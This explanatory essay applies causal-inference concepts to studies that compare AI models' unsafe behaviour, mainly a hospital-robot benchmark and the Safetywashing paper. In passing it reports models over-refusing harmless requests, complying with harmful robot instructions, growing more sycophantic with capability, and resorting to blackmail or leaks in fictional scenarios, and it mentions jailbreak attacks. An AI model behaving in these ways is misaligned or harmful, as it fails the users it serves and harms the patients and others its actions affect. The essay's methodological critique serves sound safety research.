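# What comparisons across AI models can show about the causes of unsafe behaviour

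## Association, cause and risk factor when the subjects are AI models

A cross-sectional study of AI models tests each model in a set once, records properties such as its size or release date, and reports which properties are associated with unsafe behaviour. Epidemiologists use the same design when they measure weight and blood pressure in a few thousand adults on one occasion to see whether the two are associated. In studies of models, the set of models is the panel, and the measured behaviour, usually the share of test scenarios in which a model acts unsafely, is the outcome. The design is easy to run because it needs no access to the training process. Its weakness is that a property can be associated with a behaviour without influencing it.

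*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) is a typical case. Nakao and Takemoto put 72 large language models in charge of a simulated robot in a hospital room and gave each one 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or to give one patient another's medication. They measured the violation rate, the share of responses in which a grading model found a breach of the American Medical Association's ethical principles. The rate averaged 54.4% and ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%. Newer models tended to have lower violation rates, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between release date and violation rate, where −1 would mean that every new release had a lower rate than the one before. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, Nakao and Takemoto call size and release date the "primary determinants" of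 safety.

"Determinant" is a causal word, and the correlation alone doesn't earn it. It allows three readings.

A model's release date is at best a proxy for changes in training, which may be a cause. Developers have changed how they train models to refuse, and Nakao and Takemoto credit part of the trend to such advances. The date itself has no effect, since Llama 3 would have given the same answers if Meta had released it unchanged two years later.

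Alternatively, a third factor may influence both release date and violation rate. The panel's Claude models all belong to generations 4 to 4.6, from 2025 and 2026, and their violation rates average 13.5%. Its Llama models all build on the 3 to 3.2 series, which Meta released in 2024, and average 80.7%. Comparing one developer's recent, cautious models with another's older, laxer ones would show a downward trend even if neither developer changed anything between releases. The developer would then be a confounder, a common cause of the property (release date) and the outcome (violation rate). Differences between developers can't fully explain the trend, since the correlation remains among proprietary models alone (−0.40) and among open-weight models alone (−0.46), and rates also fall with date within the Claude and GPT families. The trend is weaker or uneven in Gemini and Qwen.

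Finally, the choice of models or the method of scoring may have produced the pattern. A panel with older Claude models and newer Llama models might have shown a different slope. GPT models wrote the instructions, checked them and graded the responses, and the panel also contains GPT models. If a GPT grader gives better scores to the way recent models phrase refusals, recent models will appear safer. Nakao and Takemoto read 45 responses themselves and found the grades broadly right, but they say they cannot rule out a shared bias.

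### Where a model's properties come from

Developers build a language model in stages, and each stage determines different properties. In pretraining, the developer chooses a network with a certain number of adjustable values, called weights, and tunes them by having the network predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The number of weights is the model's "size". The developer also sets the amount of calculation, or compute, and the make-up of the text at this stage. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow or refuse instructions.

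Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it further on example dialogues, ratings of its answers, requests it should decline and, for reasoning training, problems where it is rewarded for working through long chains of steps. The developer then picks a release date, decides whether to publish the weights or only sell access, and may add filters around the model. If the weights are public, outsiders can train the model further. Nakao and Takemoto's panel includes 14 general-purpose models retrained for medicine. Outside groups made most of them, but Google built the MedGemma models on its own Gemma 3.

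One developer usually makes most of these decisions, under one budget and within a short time, so the properties vary together across models. A firm that can afford a very large pretraining run can probably also afford more safety training. A study that records only size cannot separate the effect of size from that of safety training.

### Effect and association

A causal claim is about what would have happened otherwise, and it can be probabilistic. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives the example that without my umbrella I would have been more likely to get wet. Statisticians express causal claims using potential outcomes. For reasoning training, let Y(1) be the violation rate that a particular model would have with the training, and Y(0) the rate that the same model would have without it. The causal effect of the training on that model is Y(1) − Y(0).

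Only one of the two rates can be measured, because the developer either gave the model this training or didn't. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* says of human subjects that an effect in this sense can never be seen. Epidemiologists fill in the missing value with outcomes from other people. This works if those people would have had the same outcome under the same conditions, but often they wouldn't have. Invented figures for four models show how far off the answer can then be.

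| Model | Y(0) | Y(1) | Effect | Had the training? | Rate in a study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 25% | +5 | yes | 25% |
| B | 30% | 35% | +5 | yes | 35% |
| C | 60% | 65% | +5 | no | 60% |
| D | 70% | 75% | +5 | no | 70% |

A researcher sees only the last two columns. Models with the reasoning training average 30% and models without it average 65%, an association of −35 points, although the training makes every model 5 points worse. The association and the effect differ by 40 points because the two groups would have differed by that much anyway. Without any reasoning training, A and B would have averaged 25% and C and D 65%.

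### What a risk factor is for

Someone choosing among these four models is better off with one that has had reasoning training. But someone who gives C that training, hoping to lower its rate to 30%, will raise it to 65%. The association is a good guide for choosing a model but a bad one for deciding whether to train C, and people use the term "risk factor" in both cases. Schooling and Jones (2018), in *Clarifying questions about "risk factors"*, attribute the problem to confusing prediction with explanation. An easily measured surrogate for the real cause is enough to predict who is at risk, but lowering the risk requires finding the cause itself.

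Prediction is the least demanding use of an association. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* points out that a predictive model may include any variable that improves the forecast, whatever its causal role. In Nakao and Takemoto's panel, the median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight ones, so a hospital that knows only that one model is proprietary and another is open-weight should expect the proprietary one to have the lower rate. That prediction will sometimes be wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest kind of proprietary model in the panel, had a rate of 93.3%. But the developer of an open-weight model can't lower its rate just by withdrawing the download and selling access instead, because the same weights would give the same answers unless the developer also retrained the model or added a filter.

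Explaining the differences across a panel of models means finding which properties produced them, and even a correct explanation need not identify the best thing to change. Zoh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity*, note that variants of the insulin gene account for very little of the variation in diabetes in the general population, although insulin is clearly important for treating it. The share of variation that a factor explains depends on how much the factor currently varies. If every developer in a panel gave its models the same refusal training, that training would explain none of the differences between the models, yet removing it might increase every model's rate of unsafe behaviour. Conversely, model size may well be a real cause of safer behaviour but be of no use to a clinic whose computers can run only a small model.

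Medical researchers still blur these distinctions after decades of working with them. *Prediction or causality?*, a review of 180 observational studies in leading journals from six medical fields, found that 46 conflated prediction with causation. The most common mistake in prediction studies was to interpret a predictor as a cause. Another review, *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, found that 59 of 66 articles used the term "risk factor", and some used it to mean a target for intervention without saying so. Nakao and Takemoto describe their statistical analyses as descriptive and exploratory, which fits the study's design better than the word "determinants" does.

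### The effect of changing what?

Capability is a harder case than release date, which nobody would try to change to lower a violation rate. Researchers often combine a model's results on several benchmarks into one capability score and ask whether models with higher scores behave more safely. The causal question is what a model's violation rate would be if that model were more capable. A developer could raise the score with more pretraining compute, more data or more post-training, and there is no reason to expect each to change safety in the same way. More compute might help a model detect that an innocent-sounding order will hurt a patient. More data might include more instructions for causing harm, or more medical ethics. Long post-training on useful tasks might make a model less likely to refuse. Y(1) then has a different value for each route, so "the effect of capability" has no definite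 value until someone specifies the route.

The medical models give a small example of such a split, since "medical fine-tuning" covers several different recipes. When Nakao and Takemoto compared the 14 specialised models with their general-purpose counterparts, violation rates were lower for the UltraMedical models and higher for the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models. MedGemma's rate was higher at 4 billion parameters and lower at 27 billion. Some of this variation may be noise, but the average difference (−3.4 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero) is still a poor description of what any one recipe does.

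Epidemiologists have debated the same problem with body weight. *Does obesity shorten life?* (Jones, 2024) summarises the thought experiment that opens Miguel Hernán and S. L. Taubman's 2008 paper on the question. Three randomised trials try to reduce obesity, one through exercise, one through diet and one through both. Body weight and mortality fall in all three, but mortality falls by different amounts. An observational study then compares people of different weights and reports a single number for the effect of obesity. Accepting that number means assuming that all ways of changing weight affect survival equally, which is unlikely. Otherwise, the number must refer to a blend of changes in the proportions in which they occur among people who are not obese, and nobody could carry out such a blend as an intervention.

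This problem is called a failure of consistency. Consistency is the condition that the outcome seen in a subject whose property has the value *a* is that subject's potential outcome Y(*a*). If there are several ways to arrive at *a*, and they lead to different outcomes, Y(*a*) is ambiguous. Hernán (2016), in *Does water kill?*, counts consistency among the conditions for interpreting a number as a causal effect, and on his web page he gives the effect of obesity on mortality as an example of a question that isn't a good scientific one.

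Others think this rules out too much. In *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016) object that exercise is as vague as obesity. Running may have different effects from boxing, and a 100-metre sprint from a 200-metre one, so one could always demand that an intervention be specified further. They add that how a factor is changed sometimes hardly matters. Drugs lower blood pressure by quite different mechanisms, and patients generally benefit whichever drug they take.

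Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, goes further and denies that the effect of obesity is ambiguous. He defines it as what would happen if nature set body fat to a certain level and left everything else alone, and this effect is well defined whether or not any doctor can make that change. Similarly, the pressure in a tyre changes only when its volume, its temperature or the amount of air changes, yet we still talk about the effect of tyre pressure on the ride. Knowing such effects is also useful, because someone who knew that obesity had no effect on anything they cared about could turn down a miracle slimming drug straight away.

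Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017) take an intermediate position in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*. They interpret an observational estimate for obesity as describing a complicated intervention that changes many obesity-related exposures at once. They consider the estimate of limited value to policymakers but still relevant to scientific understanding.

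Whether capability is more like blood pressure or obesity is partly an empirical question, and the answer may differ between behaviours. A model that can't put together the robot commands an instruction calls for won't carry out the instruction, whatever the reason for its incompetence, so capability is informative here even as a vague cause. Whether a competent model refuses probably depends much more on how its developer made it competent. A vague cause is enough for a regulator who only wants to know which models to watch, but a developer about to double its post-training budget needs to know the effect of that particular change, which a panel of capability scores can't show.

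### People and models as subjects

Unlike a patient, an AI model can be copied. Anyone who has its weights can change one copy, leave the other as it was and test both, which comes close to measuring Y(1) and Y(0) for the same subject. Nakao and Takemoto did something similar by changing the prompt. They reran the 17 models with violation rates above 80% after adding a reminder to behave responsibly to the instructions, and the average rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%. Each model's weights were the same in both runs, so differences in size, date or developer can't explain the fall.

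Copying a model with one property changed takes more compute the earlier in training that property is set. Changing the prompt takes almost none and extra post-training takes more, while changing the model's size or training text means pretraining again. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) studied whether models recite facts by relying on which words occur together in their training text. They describe retraining on altered text as the classic way to find out, but highly impractical for large models, so they estimated the effects from existing models and an explicit diagram of assumed causes. They also had to decide what counted as one subject, whereas a medical researcher would simply use the patient. The same difficulty arises with whole models. A model pretrained again on twice the text is the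 "same" model only in that everything up to the change was the same, and Y(1) and Y(0) have to refer to that shared history.

The other disadvantage is that there are fewer models to study, and some of them are related. A health survey can recruit thousands of people, most of them unrelated. Nakao and Takemoto had 72 models, including 17 Llama models. Several of the medical models descend from general-purpose models in the same panel, so they share a pretraining run. Nakao and Takemoto tested whether a model's family mattered after allowing for size and date and found no sign that it did, but they had only four families and call the result suggestive.

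## How a cross-sectional study of models is built

To compare models, researchers choose a set of them and record a property of each, such as its release date. They run every model through the same scenarios, score the responses and reduce each model's scores to a single rate. They then calculate a statistic, such as the correlation between release date and violation rate. Nakao and Takemoto's study of hospital robots is a useful example because they describe their choices in detail and several of those choices affect what the result means.

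### From a panel to one rate per model

No register lists all AI models, so researchers can't draw a random sample. Instead, they take models they have access to and try to cover a wide range. Nakao and Takemoto queried 26 proprietary models over the internet and ran 46 open-weight models on their own machines, with release dates from January 2024 to April 2026. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models. For regional variety, they added models from the Middle East, India, Korea and Japan to the usual Llama and Qwen. A correlation found in either set of models could differ in another selection.

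Panels also lose models during testing. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents (models that act through software tools) on up to 22 models. Only 18 had usable scores on the three benchmarks with the widest coverage. One benchmark requires built-in tool use, which some models lack, and one model too often gave verdicts that the scoring program couldn't read. Models that drop out for such reasons are probably not typical of the rest.

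A model's release date is easy to look up, as is whether its weights are public. Size is harder to record because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish it for their proprietary models. Every result about size in Nakao and Takemoto's study therefore comes from the open-weight models alone. Even for these models, size can be ambiguous. DeepSeek V3.2 has 685 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them at each step, and a researcher could defend either figure as its size.

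Nakao and Takemoto used GPT-4.1 to write 30 harmful instructions in each of nine categories, such as privacy violations or delayed emergency response. It refused for three categories, so GPT-4.1 mini wrote those. In each test, the model received a description of the patient room, a list of 11 robot skills and one instruction. It could refuse or reply with a robot command in a fixed format, and a simulated server then confirmed the action so that the model could continue. To keep conditions equal, Nakao and Takemoto switched off extended reasoning and set the randomness of the answers to its minimum. A few models didn't allow this. Gemini Pro models always use extended reasoning, and GPT-5 doesn't let users set the randomness.

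The choice of scenarios can change which models look safe. All 17 Llama models in the hospital study had violation rates above 60%, but when Al Hasan and Biswas gave Llama-3-8B toxic chat prompts from the OR-Bench benchmark, it produced unsafe content in only 0.30% of cases. The two studies used different instructions and required different forms of answer. Nakao and Takemoto suggest that training a model to refuse in conversation may carry over poorly to tasks that require structured commands.

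The grader, GPT-5.4, listed the ethical principles that each response breached and gave the response a harm score from 1 to 5. Any breach counts towards the violation rate. A different cut-off could have produced different rates, so Nakao and Takemoto also counted responses with a harm score of 3 or more. The two measures agreed almost perfectly across models. Al Hasan and Biswas used two graders, a Llama model and a Qwen model, to classify each response as refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance.

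Before the statistical analysis, each model's 270 scores are combined into one percentage, its violation rate. The 72 models gave 19,440 responses, but a study of what makes models differ has only 72 data points. The violation rate also doesn't show how a model achieved it, since a model that refuses everything will score zero. Nakao and Takemoto therefore rewrote every harmful instruction as a harmless one of similar length and measured how often models refused these. The average over-refusal rate was 11.9%, and it had almost no correlation with the violation rate across all the models (−0.10). However, the correlation was −0.89 among the seven Claude models and −0.82 among the seven Gemini models, so within those families, models with fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless requests.

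### Rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, is the statistic that most of these studies report. It replaces each value with its position in the panel and asks how well two orderings agree. If no two models tie, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. Identical orderings give +1 and opposite ones give −1.

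Five of the models that Wang and colleagues tested serve as an example here. The first measure is each model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The second is its safety score on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks. A model's safety score is higher the less of each task it completes.

| Model | GPQA | Rank | AgentHarm safety | Rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
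| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4% | 1 | 0.89 | 5 | 16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 2 | 0.31 | 2 | 0 |
| Mistral-Large | 44.0% | 3 | 0.24 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.3% | 4 | 0.60 | 3 | 1 |
| o3-mini | 77.2% | 5 | 0.77 | 4 | 1 |

S is 22, so ρ is 1 − 132/120, or −0.10. Someone who saw only these five models would conclude that scientific knowledge and safety are unrelated. Without Llama-3.1-8B, ρ is +0.80. The choice of panel can therefore greatly change the result, although larger panels are less sensitive to a single model.

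Because ρ uses only the order of the values, it is the same whether a researcher measures size in billions of weights or on a logarithmic scale, and one extreme model can't dominate the result. But ρ doesn't show how large the differences between values are. If the violation rates in a panel ran from 50% to 51% and fell with every release, ρ would be −1, even though the difference would be too small to matter to a hospital.

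The correlation of −0.61 between release date and violation rate in the hospital study is a ρ of this kind. Across the 46 open-weight models, ρ between size and violation rate was −0.36, so larger models tended to be safer, but with many exceptions. Nakao and Takemoto also used ranks to compare proprietary and open-weight models. They applied the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks all the models together and checks whether one group ranks higher than chance would produce. The two medians, 23.7% and 72.8%, are far enough apart that chance is a very unlikely explanation (p < 0.0001), but the test cannot identify why they differ.

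### Regression and the family intercept

A rank correlation deals with one property at a time. If the newer models in a panel also tend to be larger, the correlation with date will partly reflect size. Regression handles several properties together by fitting an equation that predicts each model's rate from all of them. Nakao and Takemoto used a version called a mixed model, which also allows for family. In words, it has two parts:

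rate = baseline of the model's family + β₁ × size + β₂ × release date + error

family baselines ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

β₁ is the expected difference in violation rate between two models with the same family and release date whose sizes differ by one unit. The second line makes the baseline a "random intercept", meaning that each family's baseline is assumed to be drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ².

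Nakao and Takemoto fitted the equation to 45 open-weight models in four families, leaving out families with only one member. They took the logarithm of size, then expressed both size and release date in standard deviations from the average, but left the violation rate as a proportion. The estimates were −0.105 for size and −0.130 for release date. A model one standard deviation larger on the logarithmic scale therefore has a violation rate 10.5 percentage points lower, at the same release date, and one standard deviation later in release date goes with a rate 13.0 points lower. Their table calls these "standardized coefficients", a term that often means the outcome is in standard deviations too, which would make −0.105 a very small effect. The intercept confirms that the outcome was not standardised, because it is 0.692, the predicted rate (69.2%) for a model of average size and date, and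 would otherwise be close to zero.

Equal steps on a logarithmic scale are equal multiples of size. If the standard deviation were 0.7, an increase of one standard deviation would mean about five times as many weights, whether from 1 billion to 5 billion or from 14 billion to 70 billion.

The 95% confidence intervals run from 5.5 to 15.4 points for size and from 8.5 to 17.6 for date, so the data don't establish that either goes with a larger difference than the other. The unexplained variance is 0.022, so actual rates typically differ from the predicted rates by about 15 points. The linear equation can also predict impossible rates, such as a violation rate of 116% for a model two standard deviations below average in both size and date.

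Logistic regression avoids impossible predictions by modelling the odds of a violation. Nakao and Takemoto fitted such a model to all 12,150 individual responses from the same 45 models. The coefficients, −0.608 and −0.692, mean that the odds fall by about 46% for each standard deviation increase in size and by about half for each standard deviation increase in date. The agreement with the earlier regression suggests that the result doesn't depend on the form of the equation. It supports the conclusion less strongly than the number of responses suggests, because they come from only 45 models.

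*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) covers about 240 models and measures stated opinions rather than unsafe behaviour. It uses beta regression, another method for outcomes between 0 and 1. The regression includes release date, price, whether the weights are open, and reasoning level, with a random intercept for each developer instead of each family.

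A random intercept is a compromise between ignoring the groups and treating each one separately. Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, explains it with trees that grow at several sites. The method pulls each site's estimated baseline towards the overall mean, and it pulls harder at sites with few trees. The pull also depends on σ², the variance between site baselines. It is strongest when σ² is zero, where all sites share one baseline and the grouping has no effect, and it disappears as σ² approaches infinity, where each site keeps its own independent baseline.

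### How far "primary determinants" can be trusted

Nakao and Takemoto estimated the variance between families (σ²) as zero. They infer that size and recency largely explain the differences between open-weight families, and that family-specific training and safety practices explain little. This inference makes the abstract's phrase "primary determinants" sound plausible, because developer practice is the obvious alternative explanation.

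Nakao and Takemoto's caution about having only four families also applies to the two coefficients. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022) point out in *Fixed or random?* that a mixed model with an estimated group variance of zero is virtually the same as a regression that omits the groups. The hospital study's 42 degrees of freedom match such a regression, with 45 models minus one intercept and two slopes. So although Nakao and Takemoto tried to adjust for family, −0.105 and −0.130 are the coefficients they would have found if they had never recorded it.

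Four groups are too few for that result to count as evidence that families don't matter. Ecologists commonly ask for at least five groups, and sometimes eight, before they trust an estimated group variance. Psychologists ask for 10 to 20 and sociologists for 30 to 50, though Oberpriller and colleagues know of no systematic analysis behind any of these thresholds. Gomes simulated data with 3, 5 or 10 sites and found that mixed models tended to underestimate the variance between sites.

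The same simulations are encouraging for estimating the effects of size and date, because the estimated slopes were correct on average even with three sites. But Gomes generated the predictors at random, independently of site. In the hospital study, family and date are correlated, because the Qwen and Gemma models continue into later generations than the Llama models. In a regression without family baselines, the estimated effect of release date would therefore include part of the effect of any differences in the developers' training.

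Oberpriller and colleagues recommend switching to fixed effects when a mixed model returns a zero variance. Each family then gets its own unconstrained baseline, and the slopes depend only on comparisons within a family. Nakao and Takemoto report only the random-intercept version. A fixed-effects fit to the same 45 models would take minutes and would better show whether size and date still matter once family is held constant.

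The regression also leaves out the largest family difference in the study, because it requires model sizes and so excludes every proprietary model. Average violation rates in the three main open-weight families are 63.4% for Qwen, 64.4% for Gemma and 80.7% for Llama. Size and date might explain the gap of about 17 points between Llama and the other two, but not the 67-point gap between Llama and Claude. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Nakao and Takemoto take Llama's high violation rates even at 70 billion weights as a sign that training data and alignment procedures matter more than size.

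Al Hasan and Biswas draw that second conclusion from their whole panel, in which refusal and harmful compliance varied less within model families than between them. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, for example, refusals of harmless prompts on a hate-speech benchmark stayed between about 6% and 9%, and harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%. They attribute this stability to each developer's post-training, but they did not measure post-training, and members of a family also share pretraining text and architecture. The differences between families were not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance), which they explain by the small number of generations per family.

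The two studies cover some of the same model families but reach nearly opposite conclusions about developer practice. Neither recorded what developers did in training. They use model family or release date as a proxy for it, and their conclusions depend on which proxy the researchers use to explain differences in the models' behaviour.

### Capability as a single score

Size is a crude measure of what a model can do, since a small recent model may outperform a large old one. Researchers who want to relate safety to ability often use a combined benchmark score, or capability composite, instead. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) brought this approach to the study of safety benchmarks. The models it covered, such as Llama 2 and 3, Mixtral and Qwen 1.5, are now several generations old, so its results are mainly of historical interest, but later studies still use the method.

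Ren and colleagues built a table with one row per model and one column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medical examinations and common sense. They rescaled every column to mean 0 and variance 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. They then computed the first principal component, which gives each benchmark a weight. The weights are chosen to make the models' weighted totals vary as much as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. A model's capability score is its weighted total. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, Llama-3 8B scored 1.10 and Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

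With two benchmarks whose correlation r is positive, both get the same weight, 1/√2, and the component captures (1 + r)/2 of the total variance. Ranking models by the component is then the same as ranking them by their plain average. With 12 benchmarks that all correlate equally, the share is (1 + 11r)/12. The average correlation between the 12 benchmarks among chat models was 0.675, which would give 70%, and Ren and colleagues report 70.8%. The high share therefore means that models good at one of these tests tended to be good at the others, but it doesn't show that the component is one underlying ability.

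They then calculated Spearman's ρ between this score and each of many safety benchmarks, all scored so that higher meant safer. These are some of the results for 26 chat models.

| Benchmark | A high score means | ρ with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral norms | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | +0.79 |
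| Discrim-Eval | treating demographic groups alike | +0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | resisting attacks written by people | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | restraint in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. A developer could train a bigger model, see these scores rise and announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing". They recommended that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that designers aim for a low correlation.

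The paper calls a correlation "low" if it is below 0.40, and in practice this includes negative correlations as strong as −0.50. This makes sense for detecting safetywashing, because nobody can use a score that gets worse to advertise a bigger model. For studying the causes of unsafe behaviour, the negative correlations are at least as interesting. More capable models in this panel were more sycophantic, and the correlation was nearly as strong as those that prompted concern about safetywashing.

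Some benchmarks once classed as safety measures have also since been used to measure capability. Ren and colleagues counted GPQA as a safety benchmark, because its creators had designed it for research on supervising very capable models, and found that it correlated at 0.78 with capability. Wang and colleagues measure capability as the simple average of standardised scores on GPQA and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They also tried a principal component analysis that included the safety scores, but 18 models and five variables were too few to support any common factor. *Safetywashing* classed Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, as an alignment benchmark. *PropensityBench* (2025) uses Arena ratings to measure capability and reports a correlation of only about 0.10 with safety.

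The correlation between capability and safe behaviour can be positive for one behaviour and negative for another, so a single panel can support opposite claims about whether capability makes models safer. In Wang and colleagues' panel, models with a higher capability composite score did better at customer-service tasks (ρ = +0.60) but were more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios (ρ = −0.44 between the composite and avoiding these actions).

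### The objection from newer models

adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, presented the results of *Safetywashing* on the forum LessWrong, where readers questioned the method. A commenter called shash42 argued that the correlations describe the history of AI development more than they describe the benchmarks. More capable models tend to come out later, when developers have more safety research to draw on, so capability and safety could rise together even if neither affected the other. The pattern could also reverse. If developers began to remove hazardous knowledge from their newest models, the strong negative correlation for WMDP would turn positive without any change to the test. And anyone who wanted to lower a benchmark's correlation could do so by choosing more models that had undergone special safety training.

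The co-author adamk agreed that the correlations shouldn't be read as an "intrinsic or causal connection" between capability and a safety benchmark. They depend on which models are included and which capability benchmarks make up the composite, and adamk did not claim that they would persist in future models. adamk described them as a practical starting point for guessing which safety problems will remain as models grow.

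The paper is less careful. It states that scores on many safety benchmarks can rise "simply by increasing the capabilities of the model", which is a claim about what would happen if a developer made a model more capable. Some of the evidence supports this claim better than the objection allows. Ren and colleagues tested 27 base models separately. These models have not gone through post-training, so a growing amount of refusal training can't produce a correlation among them. Their correlation with capability was 0.70 for TruthfulQA, compared with 0.81 among chat models, and −0.66 for sycophancy, almost the same as among chat models. Newer base models may still differ in other ways, such as cleaner training text, so shash42's point still applies in a narrower form.

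Another commenter, nostalgebraist, objected that a correlation doesn't measure how much a score varies across models. A benchmark on which all models score nearly the same could correlate perfectly with capability and still be useless for advertising a new model. adamk largely accepted this too, and said that the variance of scores across models would have been a more natural way to make the point.

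Even the practical use that adamk defended requires the relationship to be stable, but adamk and colleagues noted in a footnote to their post that TruthfulQA appeared to be less correlated with scale among weaker models. adamk thought the method made most sense among models trained with the same mix of techniques, or even within one family. Limiting comparisons this way would remove some of the differences in safety work that shash42 had in mind, but it would leave far fewer models to compare.

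## Common causes behind a property and unsafe behaviour

Researchers who compare models from several families have to correct for common causes statistically, so they must first decide what those causes are. Reasoning training is a useful example, because the developers who choose which models get it also make many other choices that affect how safely those models behave.

### A causal graph for reasoning training

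A causal graph is a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. The arrow of interest runs from reasoning training to the rate of unsafe behaviour. The developer affects both variables, because only some developers have the money and expertise for reasoning training, and developers differ in how they filter training data and test for harm. Release date also affects both, because almost no model from 2023 had reasoning training, and developers had less safety research to draw on at the time. Safety-training effort affects the rate of unsafe behaviour and depends on the developer and the date. It may also affect whether a model gets reasoning training, for instance if a company won't release a reasoning model until its safety team is large enough to test one.

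These arrows connect reasoning training to the unsafe rate by routes that don't involve the training's effects. For example, one route runs backwards from reasoning training to the developer, then forwards to the unsafe rate. A route that starts backwards along an arrow into the property is a back-door path. Comparing only models by the same developer blocks this path, because the developer no longer varies. The path through release date stays open unless the models also came out at about the same time.

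Suppose that a set of variables C blocks every back-door path and that reasoning training affects none of them. Judea Pearl's back-door formula then gives the average rate that the panel would have if every model had the value *x* of the property:

average Y(*x*) = Σ (average rate among models with X = *x* and C = *c*) × (share of all models with C = *c*)

The sum runs over all values *c*. A crude comparison adds up the same group averages but weights each one by the group's share of the models with X = *x*, instead of its share of all models. The formula works only if every group contains both kinds of model. If a developer makes only reasoning models, there is no rate for its models without reasoning training, so a researcher has to guess that rate or leave the developer out.

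### When grouping reverses the result

An invented example with twenty models shows how much the weights can matter. Careful developers made eight of the ten models with reasoning training but only two of the ten without it.

| | With reasoning training | Without reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developers | 8 models, 15% unsafe | 2 models, 10% unsafe |
| Other developers | 2 models, 55% unsafe | 8 models, 50% unsafe |
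| Crude average | 23% | 42% |
| Back-door average | 35% | 30% |

Reasoning models are 5 points less safe than other models both at careful developers and at the remaining developers, but the crude comparison makes them look 19 points safer. Each group of developers accounts for half of the 20 models, so the back-door formula weights the two groups equally and recovers the 5-point difference.

The omitted-variable formula shows where the other 24 points come from:

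crude difference = effect + (confounder's effect × its imbalance)

This follows from writing each model's rate as a + bX + gU, where X is 1 for models with reasoning training and U is 1 for models from less careful developers. The average rate is a + b + g × (share with U = 1) among the reasoning models and a + g × (share with U = 1) among the others. Subtracting the second average from the first leaves b plus g times the difference between the two shares. In the example, b is 5 and g is 40. Less careful developers made 20% of the reasoning models and 80% of the others, so the imbalance is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the difference in average rates is 5 + 40 × (−0.6) = −19.

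The training has the same effect at both kinds of developer here. If the effects differed, the formula would still hold, with b as the average effect among the models that had the training and g as the gap between the two kinds of developer among the models that didn't.

A much smaller imbalance could also have hidden the harm. With a gap of 40 points between developers, any imbalance beyond 12.5 percentage points in the same direction makes a harmful 5-point effect look beneficial. If careful developers had made six of the ten reasoning models and four of the ten others, reasoning models would still have looked 3 points safer. A second confounder, such as release date, adds another product to the formula. The products can have opposite signs, so a crude difference near zero doesn't mean the property has no effect.

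A reversal of this kind is known as Simpson's paradox, after the statistician Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. The figures alone can't show whether the grouped or the overall comparison is right, so the choice has to come from the causal graph. Suppose the table had the same figures, but its rows separated models that check a request against their developer's rules before answering from models that don't, and reasoning training had created this habit of checking. If the two sets of ten models were otherwise alike, the training would have lowered the unsafe rate by 19 points. The grouped comparison would instead make the training appear to raise the rate by 5 points, because it holds fixed the habit through which the training works.

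### Does reasoning explain the safest open models?

The largest recent attempt to rank such properties is structured like the invented example, except that nobody has measured how careful the developers were. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open-weight models from 13 families, with between 3 and 235 billion weights, released between September 2023 and December 2025. They used about 22,000 harmful prompts from five public test sets, two of which include prompts disguised by 56 known attack methods. They tested each model on the prompts as given and then under four additional attacks of increasing strength. For the overall ranking, they took each model's highest unsafe rate under any additional attack on each test set and averaged the five rates.

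The three safest models were GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B, all of which can reason at length before answering. Li and colleagues conclude that the ranking confirms "the significant advantage of integrated reasoning and self-reflection mechanisms".

The same three models also share an architecture, mixture of experts, in which only some of the weights are active at each step. Li and colleagues are more careful about the architecture's effect, which they say remains unclear because the models' safety data, training methods and alignment efforts aren't directly comparable. This is an equally good reason for caution about reasoning. The three models come from only two developers, OpenAI and Alibaba, and appeared within two months of each other in 2025. Li and colleagues name the likely confounder in their introduction, saying that the gaps between families may reflect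 "varying institutional investments in safety research".

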